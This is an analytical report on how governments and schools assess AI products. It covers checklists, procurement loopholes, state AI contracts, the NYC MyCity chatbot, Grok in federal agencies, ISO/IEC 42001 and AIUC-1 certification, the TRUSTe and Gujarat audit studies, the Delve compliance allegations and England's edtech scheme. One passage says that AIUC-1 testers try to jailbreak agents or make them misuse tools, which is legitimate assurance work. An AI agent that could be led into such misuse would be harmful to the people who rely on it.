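Zick and colleagues argue that AI checklists work as reminders for experts and can't replace them, just as a checklist helps a pilot fly more safely but doesn't enable a passenger to fly the plane. They studied Canada's directive and the World Economic Forum's guidelines, and spoke to officials from Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They found few gaps in the lists themselves, but worried that a generalist can't tell a satisfactory answer from a merely plausible one.

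Canada's directive, for example, requires departments to test for "unintended data biases". A tool can be equally accurate for two groups and still be biased. Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending is right about 80% of white defendants and 80% of Black defendants. Among 1,000 defendants in each group, it would make 200 mistakes per group, and it could wrongly label 200 white defendants low risk and 200 Black defendants high risk. A statistician would ask which mistakes the tool makes as well as how many, but an official shown the supplier's accuracy figures could reasonably conclude that the tool is unbiased. These numbers are invented, but Zick and colleagues describe this kind of case.

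The researchers also had a Harvard lab look for ways to obey the World Economic Forum's text while defeating its purpose. Most of the lab's ideas involved reading a requirement narrowly. A supplier could say that its model is too complex to explain, and an official might not know that a simpler model can often do the job just as well. A supplier of a tool for prioritizing vaccine recipients could report the age, gender, race and insurance status of the patients in its training data, and an official might not think to ask how many had weak immune systems or worked on the front line. The lab was brainstorming what a supplier could get past a non-expert, and did not measure how often suppliers try.

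Buyers also need expertise after the purchase. Both checklists recommend monitoring, but neither includes a schedule or specifies what to measure. If doctors start screening younger patients for cancer, a tumor detector will receive scans unlike those it learned from, and its accuracy may fall even though the supplier has changed nothing. Both checklists also recommend that a person make the final decision in high-risk cases, but people often defer to an algorithm's recommendation, so this safeguard may do little.

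Some of the governments had expert units, but officials in them said it was hard to get agencies to ask for help. The units were able to seek out buyers because governments were buying only a few AI systems a year. Zick and colleagues doubted that this would work if governments bought more, and pointed out that someone would also have to check the experts' qualifications.

The argument is weaker than it was in 2024, because an official can now give a supplier's report to an AI model and ask what is missing. A good model's output would probably include the question about immune systems. The model still couldn't examine data the supplier had withheld, and the official would have to judge the supplier's reply.

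### Purchases that bypass review

Checklists can't help with purchases that bypass them. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities. Five of the cities had no capacity to build AI. They bought it under the same rules as pencils and school buses, which typically exempt cheap purchases from most review. City employees could therefore acquire free or low-cost AI tools without the usual checks.

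The price of an AI tool is a poor guide to how many people it can harm, so a price threshold for full review makes less sense for AI than for pencils, where a small order can't waste much money. Zick and colleagues heard about a city that hired a company to record parking with cameras and analyze the footage with AI, in a neighborhood with a history of heavy policing. The project covered one city square and cost too little to need a full review.

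Governments can also buy AI unknowingly as part of other software. One government bought software for managing welfare cases without considering that it might contain AI, so it never applied its AI rules. The software used AI to decide which cases staff saw first. Purchasing rules also don't cover systems that a government builds itself. A government attorney said this was a significant obstacle to using the World Economic Forum's checklist in Brazil, where most government AI is built in-house.

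Some officials don't know that a checklist exists, and others can't tell whether their system is risky enough to need one. One official in charge of AI purchasing told Zick and colleagues that the question their office got most often was whether a system was risky enough.

These studies show that the loopholes exist, but they don't measure how many purchases go through them. Johnson and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, mostly in large cities, and finished in June 2024, when many cities were only beginning to write rules for AI. Small towns may well review AI purchases even less than large cities do.

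### What state contracts contain

When an agency does review a purchase, the contract should show what the agency asked for. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77% were boilerplate, such as clauses on what happens if a disaster prevents delivery. Another 5.3% concerned transparency, 3.0% cybersecurity, and about 2.4% fairness and accountability, which includes testing for bias. They don't explain the remaining provisions, roughly 12%, in the memo.

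The smallest category has about 90 provisions, so even if no contract had more than one, at least 120 of the 215 contracts had none.

The 77% figure is less damning than it sounds, because most contracts are largely boilerplate and Kim and Kesari give no comparable figure for ordinary software. Counting provisions also doesn't measure their strength, since one enforceable clause on testing could protect a buyer more than 20 vague ones. The memo's introduction refers to "thousands" of contracts, but the detailed count covers 215, from only three states. Kim and Kesari describe the research as ongoing and don't explain how they sorted the provisions.

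Weak contract terms can spread and last for years. The memo also uses data from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, on more than 600 state AI contracts. Over four-fifths of the contracts came through a program in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it, much as Utah's school districts joined each other's privacy agreements. The average contract lasted seven years, far longer than a supplier is likely to keep the same model.

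Michigan's experience suggests that a missing contract clause can harm people. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. According to Kim and Kesari, the contract had no meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits. They give the system's false-positive rate as 93%, apparently meaning that 93% of its accusations were wrong. At that rate, an auditor who checked 20 accusations would have found about 19 mistakes on average.

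### New York City's business chatbot

In the fall of 2023, New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot to help business owners check the city's rules. The following March, the nonprofit newsroom The Markup found that the chatbot repeatedly gave wrong answers to questions a small business owner might ask about housing policy, labor law and consumer rights, according to THE CITY (2024), which co-published the findings. Businesses that followed some of the chatbot's advice would have broken the law.

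Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online, saying the city would fix it and that it needed real-world experience. The site now carried a warning to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The warning conflicted with the service's purpose of explaining the rules, and it didn't make any answer more accurate. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot unusable and said ending it would save money, according to Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

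None of these accounts establishes what the city checked before the launch. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the software "unproven" in NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, but that doesn't show which tests the city ran or skipped. The FactSheet can't have failed here, because the Coalition published it after the launch. *New York City’s AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) describes the chatbot as the city's own creation, so purchasing rules may not have covered the whole project.

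The four instruments might not have caught the problem. The FactSheet's question about performance comes closest, but a supplier could have answered it truthfully with a figure for general accuracy, which would not show whether the chatbot got New York's housing rules right. Canada's assessment is for systems that make or support administrative decisions, so it might not apply to a chatbot that only gives information. The model card required under M-26-04 describes the underlying model, which may be excellent in general and still get local law wrong. OMB says that agencies may want more documents for models that the public will use, but it leaves that decision to the agencies.

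A short test would probably have worked better. The city's lawyers could have written 50 questions to which they knew the answers. If the chatbot got one in ten such questions wrong, its chance of answering all 50 correctly would be about 0.5% (0.9^50). This complicates the argument of Zick and colleagues, because such a test requires expertise in the city's rules rather than in AI, and a city government already employs people with that expertise.

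### Grok in federal agencies

In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed an 18-month contract to supply its model Grok to federal agencies for $0.42 per agency. A city's price threshold would exempt a purchase this small from review, but M-26-04 has no such threshold. Grok is also available on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform that serves more than 3 million people.

Hickok reports that Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and responses questioning how many people were killed in the Holocaust. Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was among the groups that warned OMB against using Grok, so this is a critic's account. The account also doesn't show how Grok has behaved in government offices, because agencies may have a different version from the one the public uses.

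The public can't see what evaluations the government ran either, as Hickok points out. Reviewers may have missed the problem, or found it and accepted it, or there may have been no review. The government couldn't have applied M-26-04 when it made the purchase, because OMB issued the memo three months later. Agencies should add the memo's terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

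If M-26-04 had been in force when xAI first released Grok 4, its requirement to request a model card might have helped. xAI published no card at the time, so an agency that insisted on one would have had a reason to wait. In the card it published later, xAI acknowledged political bias but, according to Hickok, gave no meaningful detail on what it was doing about it. The card for the next version, Grok 4.1, doesn't contain the word "bias". OMB sets no minimum content for a card, so both cards would probably satisfy the requirement, and a hurried official might even prefer the one for Grok 4.1.

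The optional request for bias test results would have been more useful. OMB gives the example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics. But the supplier would still choose the prompts, and a test that compared Grok's replies about the two main US parties could easily miss false claims about South Africa.

### What checklists do besides detect

The best argument for these checklists is that they can be useful even when they detect little unsafe behavior. If New York had written down a maximum error rate for its chatbot before launch, the reporters' investigation could have shown that the chatbot failed the city's own standard. As it was, almost two years passed between the investigation and the plan to shut the chatbot down.

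Published records also let outsiders find mistakes. Anyone can read the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps staff manage benefit claims, see that it scored 30 points and needed no peer review, and dispute the answers behind the score. Zick and colleagues consider this openness essential because even experts miss things, but found that governments shared relatively little.

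A checklist can also help by creating duties. OMB tells agencies to make the required documents a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. GSA's clause also requires suppliers to report a material violation within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Agencies have the most power to obtain such terms before they sign. Kim and Kesari point out that changing a contract later is slow and expensive, and they recommend shorter contracts that agencies renew only if the system has passed a test.

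A checklist also gives a junior official a reason to say no. An official who doubts a product that the mayor likes can point out that the supplier left the question about performance blank. Otherwise, the official may have to argue that the product is dangerous, which is hard to prove.

A weak answer can also lead to useful follow-up questions. One supplier wrote on its FactSheet that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An agency could then ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the system. An agency employee told Kuehnert and colleagues that one supplier answered more openly because it trusted the agency not to use the form as a "gotcha".

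Strict duties could discourage this openness, because penalties encourage vague answers. Zick and colleagues also warn that agencies facing too much liability may avoid useful systems or adopt them quietly, without the proper process. But an agency has little reason to check whether the answers are true if completing the form is enough to protect it from liability.

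## How third-party certification works and when it fails

A school that accepts a certificate no longer has to judge the supplier's answer about jailbreaking. Instead, it relies on an assessor, whom the supplier usually chose and paid, and on a standard that perhaps nobody at the school has read.

### From standard to certificate

Suppose the maker of a tutoring chatbot wants a certificate under a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The process has seven steps:

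1. **Standard.** A committee of experts from industry, government and elsewhere writes the requirements, and national standards bodies vote on them.
2. **Accreditation.** ISO certifies nobody. Private certification bodies do that, and a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks that they are competent and impartial.
3. **Evidence gathering.** The supplier picks a certification body, agrees with it on which products and offices to cover, and pays. Auditors read the supplier's documents, then interview staff and look at a sample of records.
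4. **Decision.** The auditors list any departures from the standard. The supplier corrects the serious ones, and someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides.
5. **Certificate.** It gives the supplier's name, the standard, the scope and an expiry date, normally three years away.
6. **Surveillance.** Auditors return about once a year for a shorter visit and repeat the full assessment before the certificate expires.
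7. **Withdrawal.** If the supplier leaves serious faults uncorrected, the certification body can suspend the certificate and then withdraw it.

A buyer usually sees only the result of step 5. The most useful line on the certificate is the scope, because a company can have one product certified but not the one the school wants. The certifier's accreditation is also worth checking, because unaccredited firms can issue certificates too.

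SOC 2, which many US buyers request, produces a report with an accountant's opinion, though people often call it a certificate. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* describes SOC reports as certified public accountants' examinations of a supplier's controls over customer data. A Type II report covers how the controls worked over a period, often several months. According to Secureframe, which sells compliance software, other accountants ordinarily review the firms that write these reports only about every three years. A busy firm could issue hundreds of reports between reviews.

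Most of these schemes certify a management system, meaning the way a company organizes its work, rather than the product itself. An auditor of the chatbot company's management system would ask whether it has a procedure for testing replies about self-harm, who approves the results and where the records are. If the records showed 30 failures in 100 test conversations and a manager's signed decision to accept the risk, the auditor might question the decision, but the company could still conform to the standard because it followed its procedure and kept its records. A product tester would run the 100 conversations and fail the chatbot if the standard allowed only five bad replies.

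### Two certificates for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard. A company must set a policy on AI, assess what its AI systems could do to people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what it finds. One of the 38 controls listed in an annex covers testing and requires the company to define and document how it verifies its AI systems and what criteria it uses. The standard doesn't specify a number of test conversations or a maximum failure rate, so the auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan.

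The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for AI agents, introduced the AIUC-1 certification standard in 2025. The standard covers safeguards and policies, but it also requires outside testers to try to make the agent misbehave, for example by jailbreaking it or getting it to give false answers or misuse its tools.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
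| What the assessor examines | How a company manages its AI | A particular AI agent and the safeguards around it |
| Testing of the system | The company chooses and runs its own tests, and the auditor looks at the records | Outside testers attack the agent and grade what it does |
| How often | Yearly visits, with a full assessment every three years | Tests at least every three months, with a new certificate every year |
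| Some holders | Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Microsoft for 365 Copilot | ElevenLabs, for its voice agents |

Amazon's cloud business announced its ISO certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. These certificates usually last three years, so both should remain valid past the end of 2026. Neither covers a small company that builds a tutor on one of their models. Microsoft obtained a certificate for 365 Copilot in 2025, but it doesn't cover Microsoft's school products.

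AIUC-1 is closer than ISO certification to what a school wants to know, and its quarterly tests are better suited than yearly audits to products whose models change every few months. But a business agent that has passed tests on refunds and data leaks may still handle a distressed 13-year-old badly, so a school would have to ask for details of the tests.

Insurance may make certification more reliable, because an insurer that covers an agent's mistakes loses money if it certifies a bad agent. That gives it a better incentive than most certifiers have. But the incentive applies only to harms that lead to claims, and a student who gets a cold reply after hinting at suicide is unlikely to file one.

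Neither certificate has a public record that compares certified products with uncertified ones on measured behavior. The closest comparisons come from websites and factories.

### Who applies for a seal

In the 2000s many websites displayed privacy seals to reassure visitors. The best known came from TRUSTe, which charged a site up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared the sites that held seals with the results of automated safety tests on about half a million popular sites.

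The tests came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software browsed each site like a careless customer. It entered a new email address in every form and counted the messages that followed. It installed each site's programs on a disposable virtual computer and scanned for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this in the paper.

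| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

On average, therefore, visitors were wrong to trust a site because of its TRUSTe seal. The likely cause is adverse selection, in which buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones, and the bad ones have more reason to sign up for anything that makes them look good. A famous shop gains little from a seal, but a site that makes money by collecting email addresses may gain a lot and will pay for one if it is easy to get.

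TRUSTe's checks relied heavily on what sites said about themselves and on complaints from users. Since January 2003 it had received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its own fact sheet listed two withdrawn certificates in ten years. Its members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measure, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 sites certified in January 2006. This trend is less certain than the main result, because Edelman had no safety tests from those years and assumed that sites found untrustworthy later had always been so.

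The size of the gap also depends on which sites are counted. The 5.4% covers only TRUSTe members on an internet provider's list of popular sites, and the rate for the full membership is lower, at 3.4%.

Sites with forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than simple pages can, and they may also be more likely to want a seal. When Edelman looked only at such sites, the link between TRUSTe's seal and bad behavior was weaker but still statistically significant.

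BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, was stricter. An applicant had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Its members did better than the average site, but the evidence is thin. Three of its 287 members were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for other sites, and the difference was not significant in the regressions. For the regression restricted to complex sites, the table gives a negative figure for the seal, but the text says the favorable result held, so one of them is probably a misprint. The strict requirements also limited the program's reach. BBBOnLine issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the program to new ones.

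#### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes before being approved. It also said that SiteAdvisor was a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and that it sometimes rated sites too harshly.

TRUSTe's privacy rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send or cover the software it offered, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Similarly, apps with children's privacy certificates could still carry ads. Whether the TRUSTe seal was misleading depends on what visitors thought it meant, and few of them had read the rules.

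The study had named four sites as certified. TRUSTe replied that two had left the program, that a third had never held a certificate and appeared on its member list through a database error, and that the fourth would have to submit its software to a new program. Edelman responded in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed sites had held its seal for more than 13 months, and that the list had wrongly included some sites for 17 months or longer. A TRUSTe employee, commenting on the company's reply, wrote that some companies had left the program because Edelman had pointed them out. The admission was honest, but it means an outsider found faults that TRUSTe's own monitoring had missed or tolerated.

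TRUSTe's refusal rate is consistent with its poor results. An assessor can reject some bad applicants and still certify a group that is worse than the market as a whole if enough bad companies apply.

### Who pays the auditor

Adverse selection arises only when participation is voluntary. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required certain polluting factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

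Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what would happen if it didn't. They ran a two-year randomized trial with the regulator in 473 factories. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the trial changed several things at once:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a factory could not reward a kind report or punish a harsh one;
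- independent engineers went back to a random sample of the same chimneys and pipes and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every factory the auditors reported was in violation, they passed at least 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%.

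Auditors in the reformed scheme were 80% less likely to report a violation as a pass. Some auditors worked under both arrangements and reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't paying them. So they knew how to measure smoke, and better training would not have fixed the problem.

The factories also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. This reduction matters more than the improvement in the paperwork, and it probably happened because the regulator punished extreme violations and could now see them.

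The trial can't show which change caused the improvement, because the factories in the reformed scheme got all of them. A buyers' consortium that copied only the random assignment might not get the same result. Repeat checks are also harder to do for AI because a chatbot's replies vary, so each check would need enough conversations to compare failure rates. Still, the basic arrangement carries over well. Suppliers could pay into a fund, and the consortium, or a government scheme like the one proposed in England, could choose the testers.

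In most AI certification, the supplier still picks and pays the assessor. The Gujarat trial shows how inaccurate reports can be when the assessed company is the customer and nobody repeats the measurements. AI auditors may not cheat as much as Gujarat's did, because a large certification body has a reputation to lose and an accreditation body supervises it.

### The Delve affair

Delve is a startup that sells software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The company says it has more than 1,700 customers.

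#### The accusation

In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for a former customer of the compliance company Delve published an analysis of leaked audit reports. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) accused the company of inventing evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about scanning devices in the section where each customer is supposed to describe its own security. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the customer had described its business.

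In all 259 Type II reports, according to DeepDelver, the auditor could not test certain controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. No company had reported a security incident, lost a customer or made a significant change in key staff. If each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers during the audit period, which is generous for startups, the chance that all 259 lost none would be less than two in a million.

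DeepDelver, who also described being a customer, said the platform supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. DeepDelver's company adopted security policies that it knew were inaccurate. An AI tool then used those policies to answer customers' security questionnaires, so the same false claims also reached buyers through those answers.

#### The denial

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve never issues audit reports, that it gives customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls and write the final report. The response attributes the shared wording to templates, which it says are normal in the industry, and describes the board minutes as starting points for customers to correct.

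Templates would explain identical lists of controls, but they are a weaker explanation for identical test results, which are supposed to depend on what happened at each company. However, Delve says the leaked files were drafts, and the shared wording can't show the most important thing, which is whether the auditors did real tests and changed the text before signing.

A second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more apologetic. In it, Kaushik, the chief executive, wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and halting any automation that touched auditors' work. Kaushik also accused the source of buying Delve's product under false pretenses to steal data, and called the posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and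 material taken out of context.

#### What is established

Both sides agree that an internal spreadsheet about audits leaked and that Delve gave customers draft reports. The Tech also reports that Y Combinator, the startup program that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". None of this establishes fraud, and Corporate Compliance Insights stressed that the allegations remained unproven. A class action naming Delve followed on April 21, 2026, according to *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a post by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software. The post treats the accusations as fact.

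The AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, has since tightened its checks on SOC 2 work in general. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) doesn't name Delve, but it describes the risk that a firm issues reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, which breaches professional standards. The AICPA now advises reviewers who see warning signs to compare several reports, often about five, because one is often not enough. It also planned to begin early contact with the leaders of these reviews on June 1.

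Like a reviewer with one file, a buyer with one report may not be able to tell that it was copied, because a copied report can look good on its own. But a district that holds SOC 2 reports from a dozen suppliers could compare them for signs of copying, and a consortium could compare reports from hundreds.

Asking for the evidence behind a report also helps. DeepDelver recalled that many large customers accepted the SOC 2 report without reading it, while others asked for the results of a penetration test, a simulated attack by hired experts. The company had never had one and lost several deals. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recommends that companies that publish security claims pick five to ten controls at random and check whether current evidence exists for each. A buyer could ask a supplier for the same check.

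### When a certificate carries information

A certificate, like a pass on a checklist, should reassure buyers only if safe products are more likely to obtain it than unsafe ones. TRUSTe's seal did not meet this condition in Edelman's data, where 0.38% of untrustworthy sites held it, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones.

A product needs to do two things to get a certificate: its supplier must apply, and it must pass. Let *a* be the share of safe products whose suppliers apply and *q* the share of those that pass. Let *b* and *r* be the same shares for unsafe products. The certificate is good news if

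*aq* > *br*.

Suppose a market has 1,000 chatbots, of which 200 are unsafe. Suppliers of unsafe chatbots are keener to get a certificate, so 20% of them apply, compared with 10% of suppliers of safe ones. The assessor passes 95% of safe applicants and 80% of unsafe ones.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Applicants | 80 | 40 | 33% |
| Certified | 76 | 32 | 30% |

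The assessor's screening helps, because the certified group is safer than the applicants. But a school that buys a certified chatbot has a 30% risk of getting an unsafe one, compared with 20% if it picks at random. For certified products to be safer than a random pick, the assessor would have to pass fewer than 47.5% of unsafe applicants. If it passed only 20% of them, 8 of the 84 certified products would be unsafe, or just under 10%.

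A tough test can also discourage suppliers of bad chatbots from applying. If they expect to fail, most won't pay the fee, and nearly all the remaining applicants may deserve to pass. A high pass rate therefore doesn't prove that a certifier is lax. If every supplier must have the certificate, *a* and *b* both equal 1 and only the pass rates matter. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, but the regulator learned very little about particulates from them because violators passed almost as often as everyone else.

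For chatbots, several things could make the pass rates of safe and unsafe products differ:

- The assessment includes the behavior that the buyer cares about. Otherwise *q* and *r* may be nearly equal, however honest the assessor is.
- Someone other than the supplier chooses the assessor, or at least repeats part of the work.
- The certified version is the one on sale, with the same model and instructions.
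- The certifier withdraws certificates when products get worse, and publishes the withdrawals.

Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes, or having regulators publish complaints about certified sites. Both would give certifiers a stronger reason to reject bad applicants. Liability could also raise fees and leave small suppliers, including some with safe products, without certificates.

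Buyers could check a scheme's results most directly by testing a random sample of certified products themselves, without warning. The sample would need to be fairly large. If 14% of certified chatbots were unsafe, a sample of 20 would contain no unsafe ones about 5% of the time, so even 20 clean results would leave considerable doubt.

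## Certification compared with buyer self-assessment

A school can apply a central rubric to a chatbot or rely on an assessor who has already done so. The choice affects what evidence the evaluator can get and how many schools a mistake harms.

### Cost and duplicated work

Suppose 1,000 schools are considering the same tutoring chatbot. If each school needs six hours to read and score the supplier's documents, they would spend 6,000 hours in total. A central team could spend 400 hours on a much deeper assessment and publish the result, or 24 minutes per school. The central assessment takes fewer total hours if at least 67 schools want the product.

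But specialists cost more than school administrators, and a school can't learn from a central assessment whether the chatbot suits its own pupils. The table uses invented rates of £30 an hour for school staff and £80 for specialists. In the last row, each school spends two hours on a local check.

| | Hours for 1,000 schools | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each school assesses the chatbot alone | 6,000 | £180,000 |
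| One central assessment | 400 | £32,000 |
| One central assessment and 1,000 local checks | 2,400 | £92,000 |

With local checks included, central assessment still costs about half as much as separate assessments, but it now needs 267 schools to break even. If only 50 schools wanted a reading tool for deaf pupils, separate assessments would cost £9,000, while a central assessment with local checks would cost £35,000. Makers of such tools might not apply for certification if they had to cover the difference through fees.

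When many schools buy the same product, separate assessments can add up to a lot of work. Teachmate (2026) reports that 2,300 schools use its platform. If each had spent six hours assessing it, they would have spent 13,800 hours in total, or about eight years of one person's full-time work. Most schools probably spend much less than six hours, so a central assessment may often replace hardly any assessment by schools. The EDDS Institute told Parliament that schools, trusts and local authorities are each expected to assess the same systems, often without the technical or legal expertise to do so, and that their judgments are inconsistent.

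A school with six hours for its assessment also can't gather as much evidence as the central team. Suppose it takes three minutes to run and grade a conversation, and the chatbot fails one conversation in 100. A school that set aside two of its six hours for this could grade 40 conversations and would have about a 33% chance of seeing at least one failure. A central team that set aside 100 hours could grade 2,000 conversations and should see about 20 failures.

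### When the assessor is wrong

Now suppose the chatbot is unsafe. A typical school would pass it 40% of the time, and the central team would pass it 20% of the time. If the schools decide separately, about 400 of the 1,000 buy it. If they all follow the central team, there is an 80% chance that none of them buys it and a 20% chance that they all do. Following the central team therefore leads to fewer unsafe purchases on average, 200 instead of 400, but when the team is wrong, every school is affected.

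Separate schools could also warn each other. If their judgments were independent, the chance that ten schools would all miss the fault would be 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000. In practice they are far from independent, because most schools read the same documents from the same supplier, and a policy that misleads one reader will probably mislead the next. Schools that had tried the chatbot with different pupils would have more to tell each other.

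Shared warnings can also be false. If ten schools each have an independent 30% chance of wrongly flagging a safe product, at least one will do so 97% of the time. A shared warning is therefore a reason to investigate, and schools would need someone with the time and skill to do that.

### Other differences between the two routes

| | Third-party certification | Buyer self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
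| Expertise | Assessors can specialize in AI | Staff know their pupils but seldom know AI |
| Independence | Depends on who chooses and pays the assessor | The school owes the supplier nothing, but may already want the product |
| Access to the system | The certifier can demand test accounts, logs and settings | Usually documents and a demonstration account |
| Cost in the example | £32,000 per product, plus £60 per school for a local check | £180 per school |
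| Duplicated work | Only the local check | The whole assessment |
| Fit to local use | General, unless schools add a check | Good, if the school tries the product as it will use it |
| Renewal | On a schedule, or when the supplier reports a change | When somebody has time |
| Who answers for a mistake | The school keeps its duties, and the certifier may limit its liability | The school |

Few schools have expertise to spare. techUK (2025), a trade association for technology companies, cited a government survey in which 72% of school IT leads were familiar with the Department for Education's digital standards but only 16% of schools met them in full. Those standards cover basics such as broadband and cybersecurity, and a school that doesn't have these basics in place is unlikely to test a chatbot carefully.

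Schools have an advantage over central assessors in judging what a product will be used for. Stone King's *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, a law firm's note for education clients, advises buyers to understand a product's purpose and use cases as well as its testing and risk assessment. A central assessor might reasonably approve a homework tutor for 15-year-olds without considering that a school would give it to nine-year-olds who are still learning English.

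Certifiers have more power than individual buyers to get access, because a supplier that refuses them may lose its certificate, while refusing one school a test account risks only one sale. In its audits, the EDDS Institute counted restricted access to a system or its documents as a risk in itself. This is sensible, because a supplier could otherwise get a better result by withholding access.

Certificates and self-assessments are both difficult to keep up to date. AI tools are changing faster than traditional research cycles can keep up with, according to *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed*, a scoping report on gathering evidence about products in England's schools. If a supplier changes its model every three months and the certifier tests once a year, then for nine months of the year the certificate describes a model that is no longer on sale. Retesting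 would be fairly cheap if enough schools shared the cost. If each retest took 100 hours, three more a year would add £24,000 in the example, or £24 for each of the thousand schools. It would be much harder for the schools to repeat their own assessments four times a year, and most wouldn't know that the model had changed.

A certificate also doesn't relieve a school of responsibility. Schools in England have had a legal duty since 2016 to provide appropriate filtering and monitoring. Powell's *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* reports a warning from the UK Safer Internet Centre, which accredits filters, that accreditation "is not a guarantee" and that schools still need to test and review what they use. England's *Generative AI* standards accept that companies further up the supply chain, such as the maker of the underlying model, have to meet some of the requirements.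 But they make the supplier that deals with the school responsible for assuring that this has happened, which gives the school one company to complain to.

### England's proposed scheme

England has so far relied mostly on suppliers and schools to apply the Department for Education's standards themselves. The Department is consulting on a certification scheme for edtech and AI products from November 10, 2026, to February 4, 2027. *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) reports that a government-funded pilot, the "edtech evidence board", had found that schools faced a "persistent challenge" in working out which products would meet their needs. Lucas reported that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had also found recurring gaps in edtech companies' compliance.

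Lucas says the scheme would cover products including filtering tools and management information systems, the databases where schools keep pupils' records. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) adds AI tutoring tools and platforms for pupils with special educational needs. Suppliers would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

An assessor can learn a lot about a pupil database from its documents and a security test, but the same kind of evidence shows little about whether an AI tutor might cause emotional harm. If both products receive the same certificate, schools could easily assume that the assessor examined the tutor's behavior as closely as the database's security, so they should ask which tests the assessor ran on each product.

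#### Who would assess the products

The Department plans to run the scheme itself, which is a little unusual. A review of accreditation schemes published by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, describes an arrangement in which a regulator typically appoints an outside body that meets a standard such as ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organizations that certify products.

One advantage of an in-house scheme is that suppliers can't switch to a more lenient certifier. Competition for customers was part of what made Gujarat's pollution audits so inaccurate. But the Department could have a conflict of interest. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government chose six companies as partners to develop AI tutoring tools for schools. If one of them applied for a certificate for its tool, the Department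 would be judging a product the government had helped create, and failing it would be embarrassing. The Department could avoid this by sending these products to an outside tester and publishing the results.

#### Voluntary or compulsory

According to Lucas, participation would be voluntary for suppliers at first, but ministers may make it a legal requirement if uptake is low. The threat may persuade reluctant suppliers to apply. It also makes uptake the measure of success, which gives the Department a reason to keep the certificate easy to get. An easy certificate carries the same risk of attracting bad suppliers as TRUSTe's seal.

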